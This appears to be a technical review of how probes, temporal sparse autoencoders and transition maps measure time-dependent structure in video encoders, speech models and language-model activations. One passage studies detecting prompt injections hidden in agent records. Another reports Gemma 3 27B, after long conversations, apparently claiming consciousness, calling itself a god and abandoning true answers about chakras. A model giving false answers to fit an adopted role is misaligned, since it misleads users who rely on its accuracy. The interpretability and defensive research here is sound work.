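Kim and colleagues used linear probes that had access to each vector's position in the clip, so their results for image encoders are more informative. The probes had to distinguish a clip from its reversal, a half-speed copy or a mirror image, in which leftward motion becomes rightward.

| Encoder | Forwards or backwards | Normal or half speed | Left or right |
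|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, one frame at a time | 65.3% | 73.5% | 97.4% |
| ViCLIP, video trained with captions | 56.9% | 70.3% | 97.5% |
| VideoMAE, video trained on pixels | 65.1% | 76.8% | 95.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, smaller version | 80.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, larger version | 79.7% | 84.7% | 98.6% |

SigLIP did nearly as well as V-JEPA at distinguishing left from right. Kim and colleagues point out that the object's position in the first time step is enough to solve this task. Someone pushing a cup from left to right usually starts with it on the left to keep it in the picture, so the probe only has to locate the cup. Researchers who tested V-JEPA alone could have mistaken its score of 98.8% for strong evidence of motion processing.

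Time direction separates the encoders much better, though SigLIP's 65.3% shows that this task also allows shortcuts. A linear probe given the frame order can compare successive frames, but it can also learn what the first frames of a clip usually look like. For example, a clip that starts with a broken glass is probably running backwards.

The speed scores depend heavily on the probe. For VideoMAE, a classifier built from the average difference across eight pairs identified half-speed clips with 100% accuracy, while the linear probe in the table reached 76.8%. The perfect score may be due to repeated frames in the slowed clips, which an encoder trained on pixels would represent distinctively.

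A harder speed test separated the encoders more clearly. Kim and colleagues showed two copies of a clip one above the other and asked whether the upper one was faster, slower or the same. A linear probe scored 36.4% on SigLIP and 86.7% on V-JEPA, with chance at 33.3%. A language model trained on captions and ordinary questions with the V-JEPA encoder answered only 33.7% correctly, although a probe on its visual input scored 83.5%. Adding training questions about altered clips raised its accuracy to 92.8% with the encoder still frozen. The original training hadn't taught the language model to use information that was already in its input.

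### A frame's content and its place in the input

Video-language models also receive a separate signal about frame order from the position encoding. A probe that predicts a frame's number may use only this signal.

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* traces this signal through the language-model part of Qwen3-VL-4B. A linear probe for frame order scored 0.27 at the input to layer 3 and 0.84 by layer 20. Scores rose similarly in the other four models probed. The rise disappeared when Qwen3-VL's position encoding was reversed but the frames stayed in their original order. The model therefore seems to build the signal in its middle layers from the position encoding.

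To find which signal determines the answer, the study plays a clip backwards with two position encodings. The first matches the new frame order. The second, called *corrected*, keeps each frame's position from the original clip, so the frame order and the position encoding indicate different directions. The table shows how often two models reported each direction of motion; chance was 25%.

| Model | Matching positions: reversed motion | Original positions: reversed motion | Original positions: original motion |
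|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Qwen3-VL's answers about the motion mostly followed the order in which the frames arrived. Molmo2's answer changed when only the position encoding changed. Both models still gained about the same amount from seeing a full video instead of one frame.

The correction also repaired the effects of shuffling in Molmo2, but not in Qwen3-VL or PerceptionLM, the third family of models tested. In Molmo2, visual tokens attend in both directions, and only the position encoding marks their order. The other two use causal attention, so each frame's keys and values also depend on which frames came before it, which correcting the positions can't undo.

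A model's bias toward the usual course of events can also interfere with its answers. When Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL models were shown genuinely reversed clips with consistent positions, 68% to 75% of their errors matched the forward event, compared with 37% expected from random errors. For example, a time-lapse of construction played backwards looks like demolition, but the models often described it as construction. Correct answers on forward clips may therefore come from the same bias.

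### Videos that require several frames

Predicting some motion targets requires several frames but not their order. If a ball moves steadily and doesn't retrace its path, the spacing between its positions reveals its speed, even when the frames are out of order. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* reports that, on the TempCompass benchmark, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL both scored 11 points higher on speed questions when given the full video instead of one frame. Shuffling the frames lowered those scores by only 5 points for Molmo2 and 1 point for Qwen3-VL. On questions about how an object changed, shuffling lowered both models' scores by about 37 points.

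| Target | One sharp frame | Several frames without their order |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Enough | Enough |
| Speed | Only what position gives away | Usually enough |
| Line of travel | Only what position gives away | Usually enough |
| Direction along that line | Only what position gives away | Only what the set of positions gives away |
| Forwards or backwards | Sometimes enough, if one knows the frame came first or last | Not enough when every clip also appears reversed |

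Direction and time order are therefore the targets that can require several frames *in order*, but only if the videos remove the shortcuts. For straight motion at constant velocity v, the covariance between position and velocity at time t is

Cov(x_t, v) = Cov(x₀, v) + t Var(v).

As long as velocity varies across clips, position and velocity are uncorrelated at one moment at most. If the starting position is independent of direction, frames at the end of the clip contain information about direction, and if the final position is independent, frames at the start do.

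A circular track avoids the problem. The ball starts at a random angle and moves clockwise or anticlockwise equally often, at the same range of speeds. At every moment, all angles are equally likely in both directions, so a single frame gives no information about direction. Every set of positions is also equally likely to come from either direction, so predicting direction better than chance requires using the order of the frames.

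For filmed events, one can approach the same guarantee by pairing each clip with its reversal:

1. Give every clip an odd number of frames and include it in both directions, with the two copies on the same side of the training and test split.
2. Give the frames the same evenly spaced position codes in both copies, so that timestamps don't reveal the answer.
3. Probe the contextual vector at the middle frame. That frame and its place in the input are identical in both copies, so any success must depend on other frames. If an encoder takes frames in pairs, the clip needs an odd number of pairs, with one frame repeated in the middle pair.
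4. Probe separate encodings of the first and last frames as well. If these already reveal the direction of time, the encoder may have passed on a clue from one of them without comparing any frames.

The middle frame is also a useful baseline for questions about events. When Kim and colleagues removed all motion by repeating this frame throughout each clip, their 2-billion-parameter model's average score on six unseen sets of questions fell from 95.0% to 37.9%, close to chance. The opening frame is a less reliable baseline for questions about order, because it often shows which event came first.

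## Temporal structure in language-model activations

Training a probe requires labels, but researchers often don't know in advance what to look for in a language model. Many therefore use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a learned dictionary of thousands. Researchers usually train SAEs on activation vectors from individual tokens in shuffled order, so training doesn't use the original order of the vectors.

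Each vector is still a contextual hidden state, so it can encode a topic from several sentences back. Shuffling removes the relation between successive vectors. Two neighbouring tokens in a sentence about photosynthesis have nearly the same context, but nothing in the training encourages the SAE to represent them with the same features.

### The prior in a sparse autoencoder

Let x_t be the model's vector at token t, z_t the list of feature activations (the *code*) that the SAE computes from it, and D the dictionary. Training minimises

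Σ_t ( ‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λR(z_t) ),

where R penalises active features. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that this amounts to Bayesian inference with the prior

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λR(z_t)).

The prior is a product with one factor per token, so it assumes that the features at one token are independent of those at the next, and that the number of active features has the same distribution at token 5 as at token 500.

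To check these assumptions, they measured activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The similarity between vectors 5 to 20 tokens apart depended on their position in the text. The preceding 500 vectors explained up to 80% of the variance of the current one. The effective number of dimensions rose with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

The 80% figure is calculated by using the current vector to choose the best combination of earlier ones, so it isn't a forecast. In Gemma 2 2B, 500 vectors can span 500 of the 2,304 dimensions. They would explain about 22% of the variance of an unrelated vector if all directions were equally common, and more if activations favour certain directions. The 80% is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the share explained by 500 vectors from another text.

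Dimensionality can grow with position even if later activations need no more features to explain them. This weakens the inference by Lubana and colleagues, who take the growth as a sign that more features are needed. They calculate dimensionality across many texts at the same position as 1/Σ_i p_i², where p_i is the share of the vectors' squared length along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If k directions have equal shares, the measure equals k. Suppose each text is about one of 100 topics, and each vector contains only its topic's direction once the topic is clear. If the opening token is always the same, all the vectors there are identical and the measure is 1. At later positions it can reach 100, although one feature per vector is still enough.

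A fixed budget of K features per token does fail when the activations vary locally in at least K dimensions. Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE with low error must then use different features for some neighbouring points. If the points lie on a circle and the budget is one feature, for example, each feature can reproduce only multiples of a single direction, so the SAE has to switch features as the point moves round. A smooth change in the model then looks like a series of unrelated events. Effective dimensionality across texts doesn't measure local variation, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

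A prior is only a starting assumption, so an SAE can still produce correlated codes from correlated vectors. BatchTopK, a common variant, limits the total number of active features across a whole batch, so it can use more features for some tokens than for others.

### Predicting from the past and encoding the rest

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which splits each vector into a predictable part and a novel part:

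1. A linear map followed by ReLU turns the current vector and all earlier ones into codes.
2. Attention compares the current code with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the past. This gives the predictable code z_p, in which any number of features can be active.
3. The dictionary turns z_p into a vector, Dz_p, which the method subtracts from x_t.
4. A standard SAE encodes the remainder as the novel code z_n, with few active features.
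5. Training minimises ‖x_t − D(z_p + z_n)‖², plus a sparsity penalty on z_n alone.

The independence assumption now applies only to the novel code. The term "predictable" is too strong for the other part, because the current vector supplies the attention query in step 2. The method finds what the current vector has in common with earlier ones, which is easier than predicting it from those alone.

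After training on a billion tokens, the method reconstructed Gemma's activations about as well as standard SAEs. On web text, the method and BatchTopK each explained 79% of the variance. The table compares the method's two parts. "Slow" and "fast" refer to gradual and rapid changes in the model's activations along a text, and tortuosity measures how much a code's path twists during a conversation.

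| Measure | Predictable part | Novel part | Standard SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's length | 74–81% | 20–26% | – |
| Variance explained alone | 11–17% | 64–66% | 60–79% |
| Similarity to slow changes | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Similarity to fast changes | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Tortuosity | about 2 | 25–30 | 25–30 |

The first two rows suggest that much of the predictable part may be nearly constant. A vector that is the same at every token can be long and still explain no variance. Lubana and colleagues see the predictable part's share of roughly 80% as matching the 80% of variance explained by 500 earlier vectors. But they subtracted the average activation before calculating the variance figure, so the two numbers measure different things.

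We would expect the remaining rows from any average of the past, since one new token changes a long average only slightly. A plain running average of the activations would be the right comparison.

The same comparison matters for their test on 50 short stories. Predictable codes were much more alike for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events, while the codes of standard SAEs were not. But tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, so an average would produce some of this difference without detecting events. Comparing pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart would remove that explanation.

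Lubana and colleagues also used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The similarities between the predictable codes for the subject, verb and object were almost the same in 50 such sentences as in 50 unambiguous versions, whereas the similarities between standard SAE codes changed sharply. They conclude that the predictable code follows the correct reading, but a code that was insensitive to grammar would give the same result.

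Their most informative test uses a structure that exists only in the prompt. They assigned ordinary words to the nodes of a small graph and gave the model a 500-token random walk, so "apple" might often appear next to "car" only because the graph connected them. A two-dimensional projection of the predictable codes recovered the graph's layout, which the other codes showed only partially. Replacing the last token's predictable code with that of another node changed the model's predictions as the graph required for four of the nine nodes, and no other code allowed this kind of edit.

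### Rewarding neighbouring tokens for similar codes

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary SAE and change its training. They reserve 20% of the features for "high-level" content such as topic. These features must reconstruct the vector as well as they can alone, and then all the features together reconstruct it again. A third term in the loss compares neighbouring tokens. If u_t is the high-level code at token t of one text, and s is cosine similarity, half of this term is the average over the batch of

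−log [ exp s(u_t, u_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(u_t, u′_{t−1,j}) ],

where j runs over the N token pairs in the batch, including the pair itself. The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is small when a token's code resembles its neighbour's more than it resembles codes from elsewhere. A feature set that never changed would make every similarity equal and leave the loss at log N, so constant codes don't help.

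A simpler penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes lacks this protection. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, it reduced probe accuracy by 0.07 for the subject of a question and by 0.10 for which question a token came from. Comparing each token with a random recent one, instead of its neighbour, raised accuracy for which question a token came from by 0.11 but lowered it for parts of speech by 0.10. The choice of comparison token thus determines which kind of information the features capture better.

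In Gemma 2 2B, the largest jumps in the high-level features were about a third smaller than in a comparable SAE without the extra term (0.10 compared with 0.15). The SAE was trained to make these jumps smaller, so the result isn't independent evidence that topics persist.

After training, a Temporal SAE reads only one vector at a time, so if one of its features detects a topic, that information must be in the vector. Temporal Feature Analysis reads many vectors, so a topic in its predictable code could come from averaging them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes that the Temporal SAE is limited by still having to reproduce each token's state. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead trains an SAE on the mean vector of a whole span, which discards the token-by-token detail and the order.

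| Method | What it reconstructs | What links the time steps | Vectors needed at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Each vector | Nothing | One |
| Temporal SAE | Each vector | A reward for similar neighbouring codes | One |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Each vector | Attention over earlier vectors | All so far |
| Turn-averaged SAE | The mean of a span | The mean itself | The whole span |

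### How long a feature's signal lasts

Both temporal methods decide in advance which part of the code should change slowly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested whether the features of standard SAEs persist without any such encouragement. For feature j with direction d_j, let p_t = d_j · x_t be the amount of that direction in the model's vector. Its persistence after τ tokens is

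R_j(τ) = (average p_{t+τ} after the feature is active at t − overall average p) / (average p_t when the feature is active − overall average p).

A value of 1 means that the whole increase remains after τ tokens, and 0 means that it has gone.

In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, persistence fell roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural documents, measured at distances τ of up to 512 tokens. It fell roughly as τ^−0.9 in a control that joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the continuity between them. By these curves, 64 tokens after a feature was active, about 26% of the signal present after one token would remain in a natural document, compared with 2% in the control.

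Luo and colleagues then tested whether a feature's past activation improves the reconstruction of a later vector. They kept the SAE fixed and added each feature's activation from τ tokens earlier, multiplied by a learned weight. In Pythia, this removed at most 0.89% of the remaining error at a distance of one token and 0.22% at 32. In Gemma, it removed about 0.40% at one token and 0.02% at 16. Past activations from the shuffled text never helped.

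These gains are tiny. Pythia's SAE already explains about 93% of the variance, so removing 0.89% of the remaining error adds only about 0.06% of the total variance. Small gains are understandable because the SAE already has the current vector, which contains whatever context the model has put there. Past activations can only restore what the SAE missed, perhaps including weak features that its budget excluded.

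### Learned timescales

A *Persistent SAE* gives each feature its own memory. If a_t is a feature's activation at token t, its state is

h_t = λh_{t−1} + (1 − λ)a_t,

and the dictionary reconstructs the model's vector from the states of all features. Training chooses a separate λ for each feature, up to a limit of 0.999. A feature with λ = 0 has no memory, while one with λ = 0.9 still has about 35% of its initial state after ten tokens without new activation.

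Most learned timescales were short. In Pythia-160M, λ had a median of 0.125 and a 95th percentile of 0.445. At the median, a feature loses seven eighths of its state at every token. The results hardly changed with the starting values or with training sequence length, from 32 to 512 tokens. Across ten models, larger ones generally had higher medians, up to 0.338 in the Pythia series, though the tested layers and model families also varied.

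In Gemma, the Persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance, as much as the best standard SAE. Its slowest 1% of features tracked the subject of a text well. In one sequence made from sentences on four subjects, the average similarity of these features' states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. The difference was only 0.03 for the same features' token-by-token activations, before any averaging. The autoencoder itself therefore built most of this subject signal by accumulating activations, much as a window probe can compute velocity from positions.

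Luo and colleagues also tried adding the memory to a trained BatchTopK SAE. In the table, a linear probe predicts the subject in Gemma from selected features. Chance AUROC is 0.5.

| Code | Variance explained | AUROC, 1% of features | AUROC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no memory | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, λ = 0.9 for all | 33% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, λ learned afterwards | 73% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
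| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The first two rows use randomly selected features, and the last two use the slowest features. The Persistent SAE is by far the best way to find a *small* set of features that track the subject. But when all the features are available, a plain average predicts the subject better, because the subject stays the same for many tokens and averaging reduces the noise. The drawback is poor reconstruction, since one long memory blurs the details of each token.

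Luo and colleagues' second application was detecting prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text that an AI agent reads. They had Gemma 2 2B read records of another model's actions and trained a linear probe at the end of the suspicious passage. Up to 350 tokens later, the slow features' states still gave a clearer signal than the fast features or standard SAEs.

The autoencoder's memory may explain little of this. Among the slow Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list as examples, the highest λ is 0.918. A feature with that λ keeps 1.4% of its state after 50 tokens and almost none after 350. Unless other features have a λ close to the upper limit, later tokens must have activated the slow features again. As Luo and colleagues suggest, the model's hidden states may still have contained the earlier context. The later text may also have differed, for example if the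 agent mentioned the suspicious instruction. They used only failed attacks, so the attacker's intended action couldn't give the answer away, but the rest of the text could still differ.

### A persistent topic or a maintained state

All these measurements could have a simpler explanation, which is that the content of the text persists and the model needn't maintain anything. An article about football mentions players, goals and matches throughout, so a feature for football would keep responding even in a model that could see only the last few words.

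The shuffled-document control can't determine whether the persistence comes from the earlier context or from the continuing topic in the later text. Joining unrelated sentences removes both, so decay should be faster in either case.

Luo and colleagues came closer with a test that followed a passage with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. Features that tend to occur together with those active in the first passage were more active for up to 256 tokens when the subject stayed the same. But the test kept the first passage fixed and changed the later text, so the words of the new document could account for the difference.

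The decisive control does the reverse, with different histories and *identical* later text:

1. Write two openings, say one about chess and one about football, with the same number of tokens.
2. Follow both with the same 200 tokens of text that fits either topic but mentions neither.
3. Compare the feature's activation at each of the shared tokens. If the SAE has a memory of its own, reset it where the shared text begins.

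When the same passage appears at the same positions after different openings, any difference in a feature's activation on that passage must come from what the model retained or retrieved from the opening. If there is no difference, the feature's persistence in ordinary documents probably came from the text. Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts and found that some features stayed active in later passages, which may suggest carry-over. But without a comparison to the same passages after a different opening, we can't tell whether those features were responding to the later text itself.

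A difference in step 3 would not show where the model keeps the information. The model could look up the opening in the key-value cache at every token, or it could copy the topic forward. Blocking attention to the opening at every layer, from the 100th shared token onwards, would distinguish the two. If the difference continues, the model must have copied the topic into the vectors or cache entries of the first 99 shared tokens. If it disappears, the later tokens were relying on the opening directly.

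### When a direction changes its meaning

A feature's signal can also stay strong while its meaning changes. Suppose a probe for true statements outputs +2 for true answers and −2 for false ones at the start of a conversation, but −1 for true answers and +1 for false ones at the end. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, although its output still separates the two kinds of answer perfectly. If the information had been lost, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%.

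In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer already filled in, and fitted a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. The *margin* is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over questions. A negative margin means the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

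A short prompt declaring "opposite day", with two examples of wrong answers, made the margin negative. The probe might have detected which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to work both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

Even the new probe reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model appears to claim consciousness, and in the other, it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's margin turned negative for questions about each conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's own answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

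The researchers had inserted these conversations as though Gemma had written them. A conversation that Gemma did take part in produced similar changes. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that the model's knowledge needn't have changed.

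On this reading, the direction may always have meant something like "the answer that fits the current role", and the probe's label would have been accurate only at first, when that answer was also the true one. In OthelloGPT, a simpler case, a direction that means "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next. A probe that also received information about the role could in principle learn when to reverse its output, but it would need training examples from many roles, since training on opposite-day examples alone did not generalize to chakras.

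The reversal also affected attempts to control the model. At the token before the answer, the researchers added a direction that normally made "yes" more likely. It still did so in the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change, so it isn't clear how common such reversals are.

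The temporal autoencoders don't address this problem. They let a feature's activation depend on its past or its neighbours, but each feature keeps the same direction throughout the text, and researchers normally give it one description. Cross-time decoding, which trains a probe at one turn and tests it at another, can detect a reversal. But a single correction for each turn wouldn't fix it, because after the chakra conversation the original sign is correct for the general questions and the opposite sign is correct for the chakra questions.

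## Measuring how hidden states change over time

How hidden states change from step to step is a separate question from what rate of change in the world they encode. Suppose a ball rolls right at two units per step, and a probe recovers that velocity from a hidden state. The part of the vector that encodes velocity can stay constant, because the velocity does, while the part that encodes position keeps changing. If the ball stops, the vectors may still change at every step, since many models add an encoding of each step's place in the sequence to its vector.

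### Training at one step and testing at another

In *cross-time decoding*, a researcher trains a probe on the vectors from step i and tests it, unchanged, on the vectors from step j. Repeating this for every pair of steps gives a matrix of scores, with one row per training step and one column per testing step. Neuroscientists use this method on brain recordings and call it temporal generalization. *An early effect of the parafoveal preview on post-saccadic processing*, an EEG study of reading, credits the method to King and Dehaene.

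*Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory* describes two basic shapes in the grid of probe scores by training and testing step. A stable code gives a rectangle of high scores, because a probe trained at one step also works at the others, while a changing code gives high scores only along the diagonal, where the two steps match. *Action Intentions Reactivate Representations of Task-Relevant Cognitive Cues* adds a third shape, "arms" of high scores away from the diagonal, which show that an earlier code has returned.

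The shape can change within one recording. In *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, people held an item in memory for a short or a long delay. The scores stayed close to the diagonal during the short delay, but spread into a broad stable region from about halfway through the long one.

*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* compares how long decoding succeeds along the diagonal with how long a single trained decoder keeps working along its row. If a feature were readable for 30 steps but each decoder worked for only 8, the network would be keeping the information while changing its format.

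A rotating code complicates the matrix. Suppose a network encodes a number s along a direction that turns by 18 degrees per step within a plane. A probe trained at step 0 then outputs s·cos(18°·j) at step j. The output is 0 after five steps, −s after ten and s again after twenty. A score far below chance therefore means the code has reversed, as it did for the truth probes in long conversations with Gemma. In OthelloGPT, where the "mine" direction switches between black and white at every move, a linear probe for black discs should produce a checkerboard matrix.

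When a probe trained at one step fails at another, it doesn't necessarily mean that the encoding has changed. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that inferring a change from this failure assumes stable noise. Suppose a vector has the entries s + n and n, where n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first and gets s exactly. If the second entry later contains unrelated noise, the same subtraction makes the estimate worse, although s is still in the first entry. A shift in the average vector can also push every output past a classifier's threshold. Subtracting each step's average before training and testing prevents that.

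Interpreting a successful transfer is simpler in an artificial network than in a brain. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant* has to argue that similar neurons are active at both times, because EEG sensors record only mixtures of neural activity. Researchers can read a network's hidden-state vectors directly and compare the probes' directions.

The same design also works across layers. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) trains one probe on vectors pooled from layers 20 to 31 of a transformer and tests it on layers 0 to 19 to find out whether the late layers' format already exists in the early ones.

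### Probing before and after an event

*Time-lagged probing* predicts the same label from hidden states at different times. A researcher picks an event, such as the start of a word, and trains a separate probe at each offset before and after it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) probed 16 speech models in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*. They synthesised audio for 116,300 pairs of sentences that differ in one word or word ending, such as "A spotlight worries Jason" and "A spotlight worry Jason". They then used linear probes to separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences, using one vector from within a second of the start of the critical word.

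In HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, which learn from unlabelled audio, probe accuracy for syntax peaked 500 to 600 milliseconds before the critical word. In Whisper and Qwen-Audio, it rose gradually and peaked around the start of the word or shortly after. He et al. suggest that the first three models learn to anticipate sounds from the way speakers blend neighbouring sounds together.

The design of the pairs makes this explanation hard to accept, because both sentences have the same words up to the critical one. A causal model given identical audio up to that point would produce identical vectors, so every probe would score 50%. But these encoders are bidirectional, so a vector from half a second before the critical word can contain information from that word. He and colleagues acknowledge that the early peaks don't prove anticipation. The speech synthesiser may also have pronounced the shared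 openings slightly differently, but probes on EnCodec, an audio-compression model, stayed at chance, so any such difference was not easy to detect in that model's vectors.

Cutting off the recording at each offset before running the model would show whether later input affects earlier hidden states. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* reports that probes for sentence type were at chance in every layer until the clause that determines the type, as expected when later words can't affect earlier vectors.

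### Positions and layers during written reasoning

A language model that solves a problem step by step may have the answer before it writes the steps. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, looked for the moment when each intermediate result becomes readable. Their problems look like "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?", with random digits, letters and plus or minus signs. They trained a separate linear probe for every token position t, layer ℓ and variable v, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. The time at which a variable becomes readable is

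t*(v) = min { t : max_ℓ accuracy(t, ℓ, v) > 0.9 },

the first position where the probe on the best layer is more than 90% accurate. Taking the best layer at each position allows for results that appear at different depths.

The table gives the highest accuracy at any position and layer in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Problem | Variable | Operations needed | Before the written steps | During the written steps |
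|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equations | B | 1 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two equations | A | 2 | 54.7% | 100% |
| Three equations | C | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Three equations | B | 2 | 49.0% | 100% |
| Three equations | A | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

Results that need one operation were readable before the model wrote anything, but the results of longer calculations became readable only as it wrote out the steps. Most of the other models tested showed the same pattern.

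The 99.7% accuracy on single operations is evidence that the network had combined the operator with the digits. If the problems were all additions, a linear probe could reach perfect accuracy using only copies of the two digits. For a sum x = a + b, it could give each candidate answer c the score 2cx − c², which is highest at c = x. But these problems mix addition and subtraction, and a linear probe with separate copies of the digits and the operator can't change the sign of b to match the operator.

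Kudo and colleagues then replaced the vectors from which B was readable with vectors from a problem with a different B. They did this from layer 12 upwards, at two token positions near the end of B's equation. When the model then wrote its own steps, its final answer always changed to match the new B. Replacing the vectors at the next three positions instead never changed the answer. The edit also had no effect when the researchers forced the model to keep the original written steps. The model apparently used the early result to write the steps, then took the answer from them. Because the edit replaced whole vectors, it may have transferred a digit of the equation as well as the result.

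In one type of problem, a variable C was irrelevant to the question. Its value was readable with 99.1% accuracy before the written steps but with at most 34.5% accuracy during them. The earlier vectors hadn't changed, so this drop shows only that later vectors didn't repeat the value.

### Fitting a transition map

A probe map shows when a quantity is readable, but not how one vector leads to the next. A *transition map* tries to describe that step with a formula, usually a linear one:

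h_{t+1} ≈ A h_t + B u_t + c,

where u_t is an outside input, such as an agent's action. The researcher records many successive vectors and chooses A, B and c to minimise the squared error. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, A has about 16.8 million entries, so researchers often reduce the vectors to a few dozen directions first or penalise large weights.

A map's R² should be compared with the R² from predicting no change. If successive values have a correlation of 0.95 and the same variance, repeating the old value gives an R² of 0.90. A map with an R² of 0.92 therefore removes only a fifth of the error left by repeating the old value.

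The eigenvalues of A describe how the state changes when the map is applied repeatedly without input. Each step multiplies an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ. If λ is between 0 and 1, the signal along that eigenvector halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ steps.

| Eigenvalue | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Halves in about 69 steps |
| 0.9 | Halves in under 7 steps |
| 0.5 | Halves in one step |
| 1 | Stays the same |
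| 1.01 | Doubles in about 70 steps |
| −1 | Changes sign at every step, like the player to move in Othello |
| cos 18° ± i sin 18° | Turns by 18 degrees per step and returns after 20 |

Measurement noise can make a slowly decaying memory appear to decay quickly, because small errors in an eigenvalue near 1 cause large errors in the estimated half-life. For example, if noise makes up 5% of the variance of a one-dimensional signal, a least-squares fit reduces a true eigenvalue of 0.99 to about 0.94, and the estimated half-life falls from 69 steps to 11.

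Eigenvalues also describe long-run behaviour better than they describe the first few steps. The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) has 0.9 as its only eigenvalue, so repeatedly multiplying any vector by it eventually shrinks the vector towards zero. But if the vector starts at (0, 1), its first entry rises to about 19 before it shrinks.

### A linear map for robot navigation

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RAE-NWM*, fitted transition maps to choose the representation for a navigation model, which predicts what a moving robot's camera will show. (They are not the group behind *Frozen in a Frame*.) They froze several image encoders and trained a linear probe on robot recordings to predict the encoding k steps ahead:

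ẑ_{i+k} = z_i + a(z_i) + B m,

where a and B are learned linear maps and m is the robot's movement and turn over the interval. DINOv2 had consistently high R² values as k increased. The compressed codes of a variational autoencoder did much worse, and so did MAE, SigLIP and ResNet50.

Each encoding comes from a single frame. The probe doesn't need the robot's velocity because m gives the robot's movement, but it still lacks the velocities of people walking past.

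The formula also can't represent interactions between the scene and the movement, because Bm is the same in every scene and a(z_i) is the same for every movement. When a robot turns left, for example, a tree moves right across the image from wherever it was, so the change depends on the scene and the turn together. Much of the probe's R² may therefore come from parts of the scene that hardly change. Comparing the probe with a version where B is set to zero, and with a baseline that predicts no change, would show how much the movement contributed.

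Shuffling the positions of DINOv2's image patches reduced the score substantially. The researchers conclude that spatial structure matters as well as the general content of the scene. That is plausible, but if each frame was shuffled differently, even two identical frames would no longer match, and the score would fall for almost any encoder that keeps spatial detail.

They then built a large generative model on DINOv2 features, and its predictions kept their structure better over 16 seconds than those of a model built on compressed codes. This result supports their choice of encoder but doesn't test the linear map, because the generative model is highly nonlinear.

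### When one linear map is too simple

*Koopman methods* keep the map linear but change the coordinates. Suppose a system follows x′ = 0.9x and y′ = 0.5y + x². No linear map of x and y can reproduce the square. If we add a coordinate g = x², the system becomes

x′ = 0.9x, y′ = 0.5y + g, g′ = 0.81g,

which is linear in x, y and g. The difficulty is choosing the extra functions. Many systems need infinitely many for an exact description, and a large set makes it easier to fit noise. A network's hidden states are already nonlinear functions of its input, so fitting a linear map to them amounts to testing whether the network has learned suitable coordinates. The navigation probe is a test of this kind.

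*Switching linear systems* use several maps and a rule or estimate for which one applies at each step. A single map can misdescribe motion that changes abruptly, such as that of a ball bouncing between two walls without losing speed. If the ball hits a wall every 20 steps, its velocity stays the same for 19 steps and reverses on the next. The best single map for the velocity alone multiplies it by (19 − 1)/20 = 0.9 at each step, which suggests a half-life of under 7 steps, although the speed never falls. Two maps, one for free motion and one for bounces, describe the velocity exactly. In a language model, a change of speaker might be a natural switch. Adding more maps always improves the fit to the training data, so the number of maps has to be chosen using held-out sequences.

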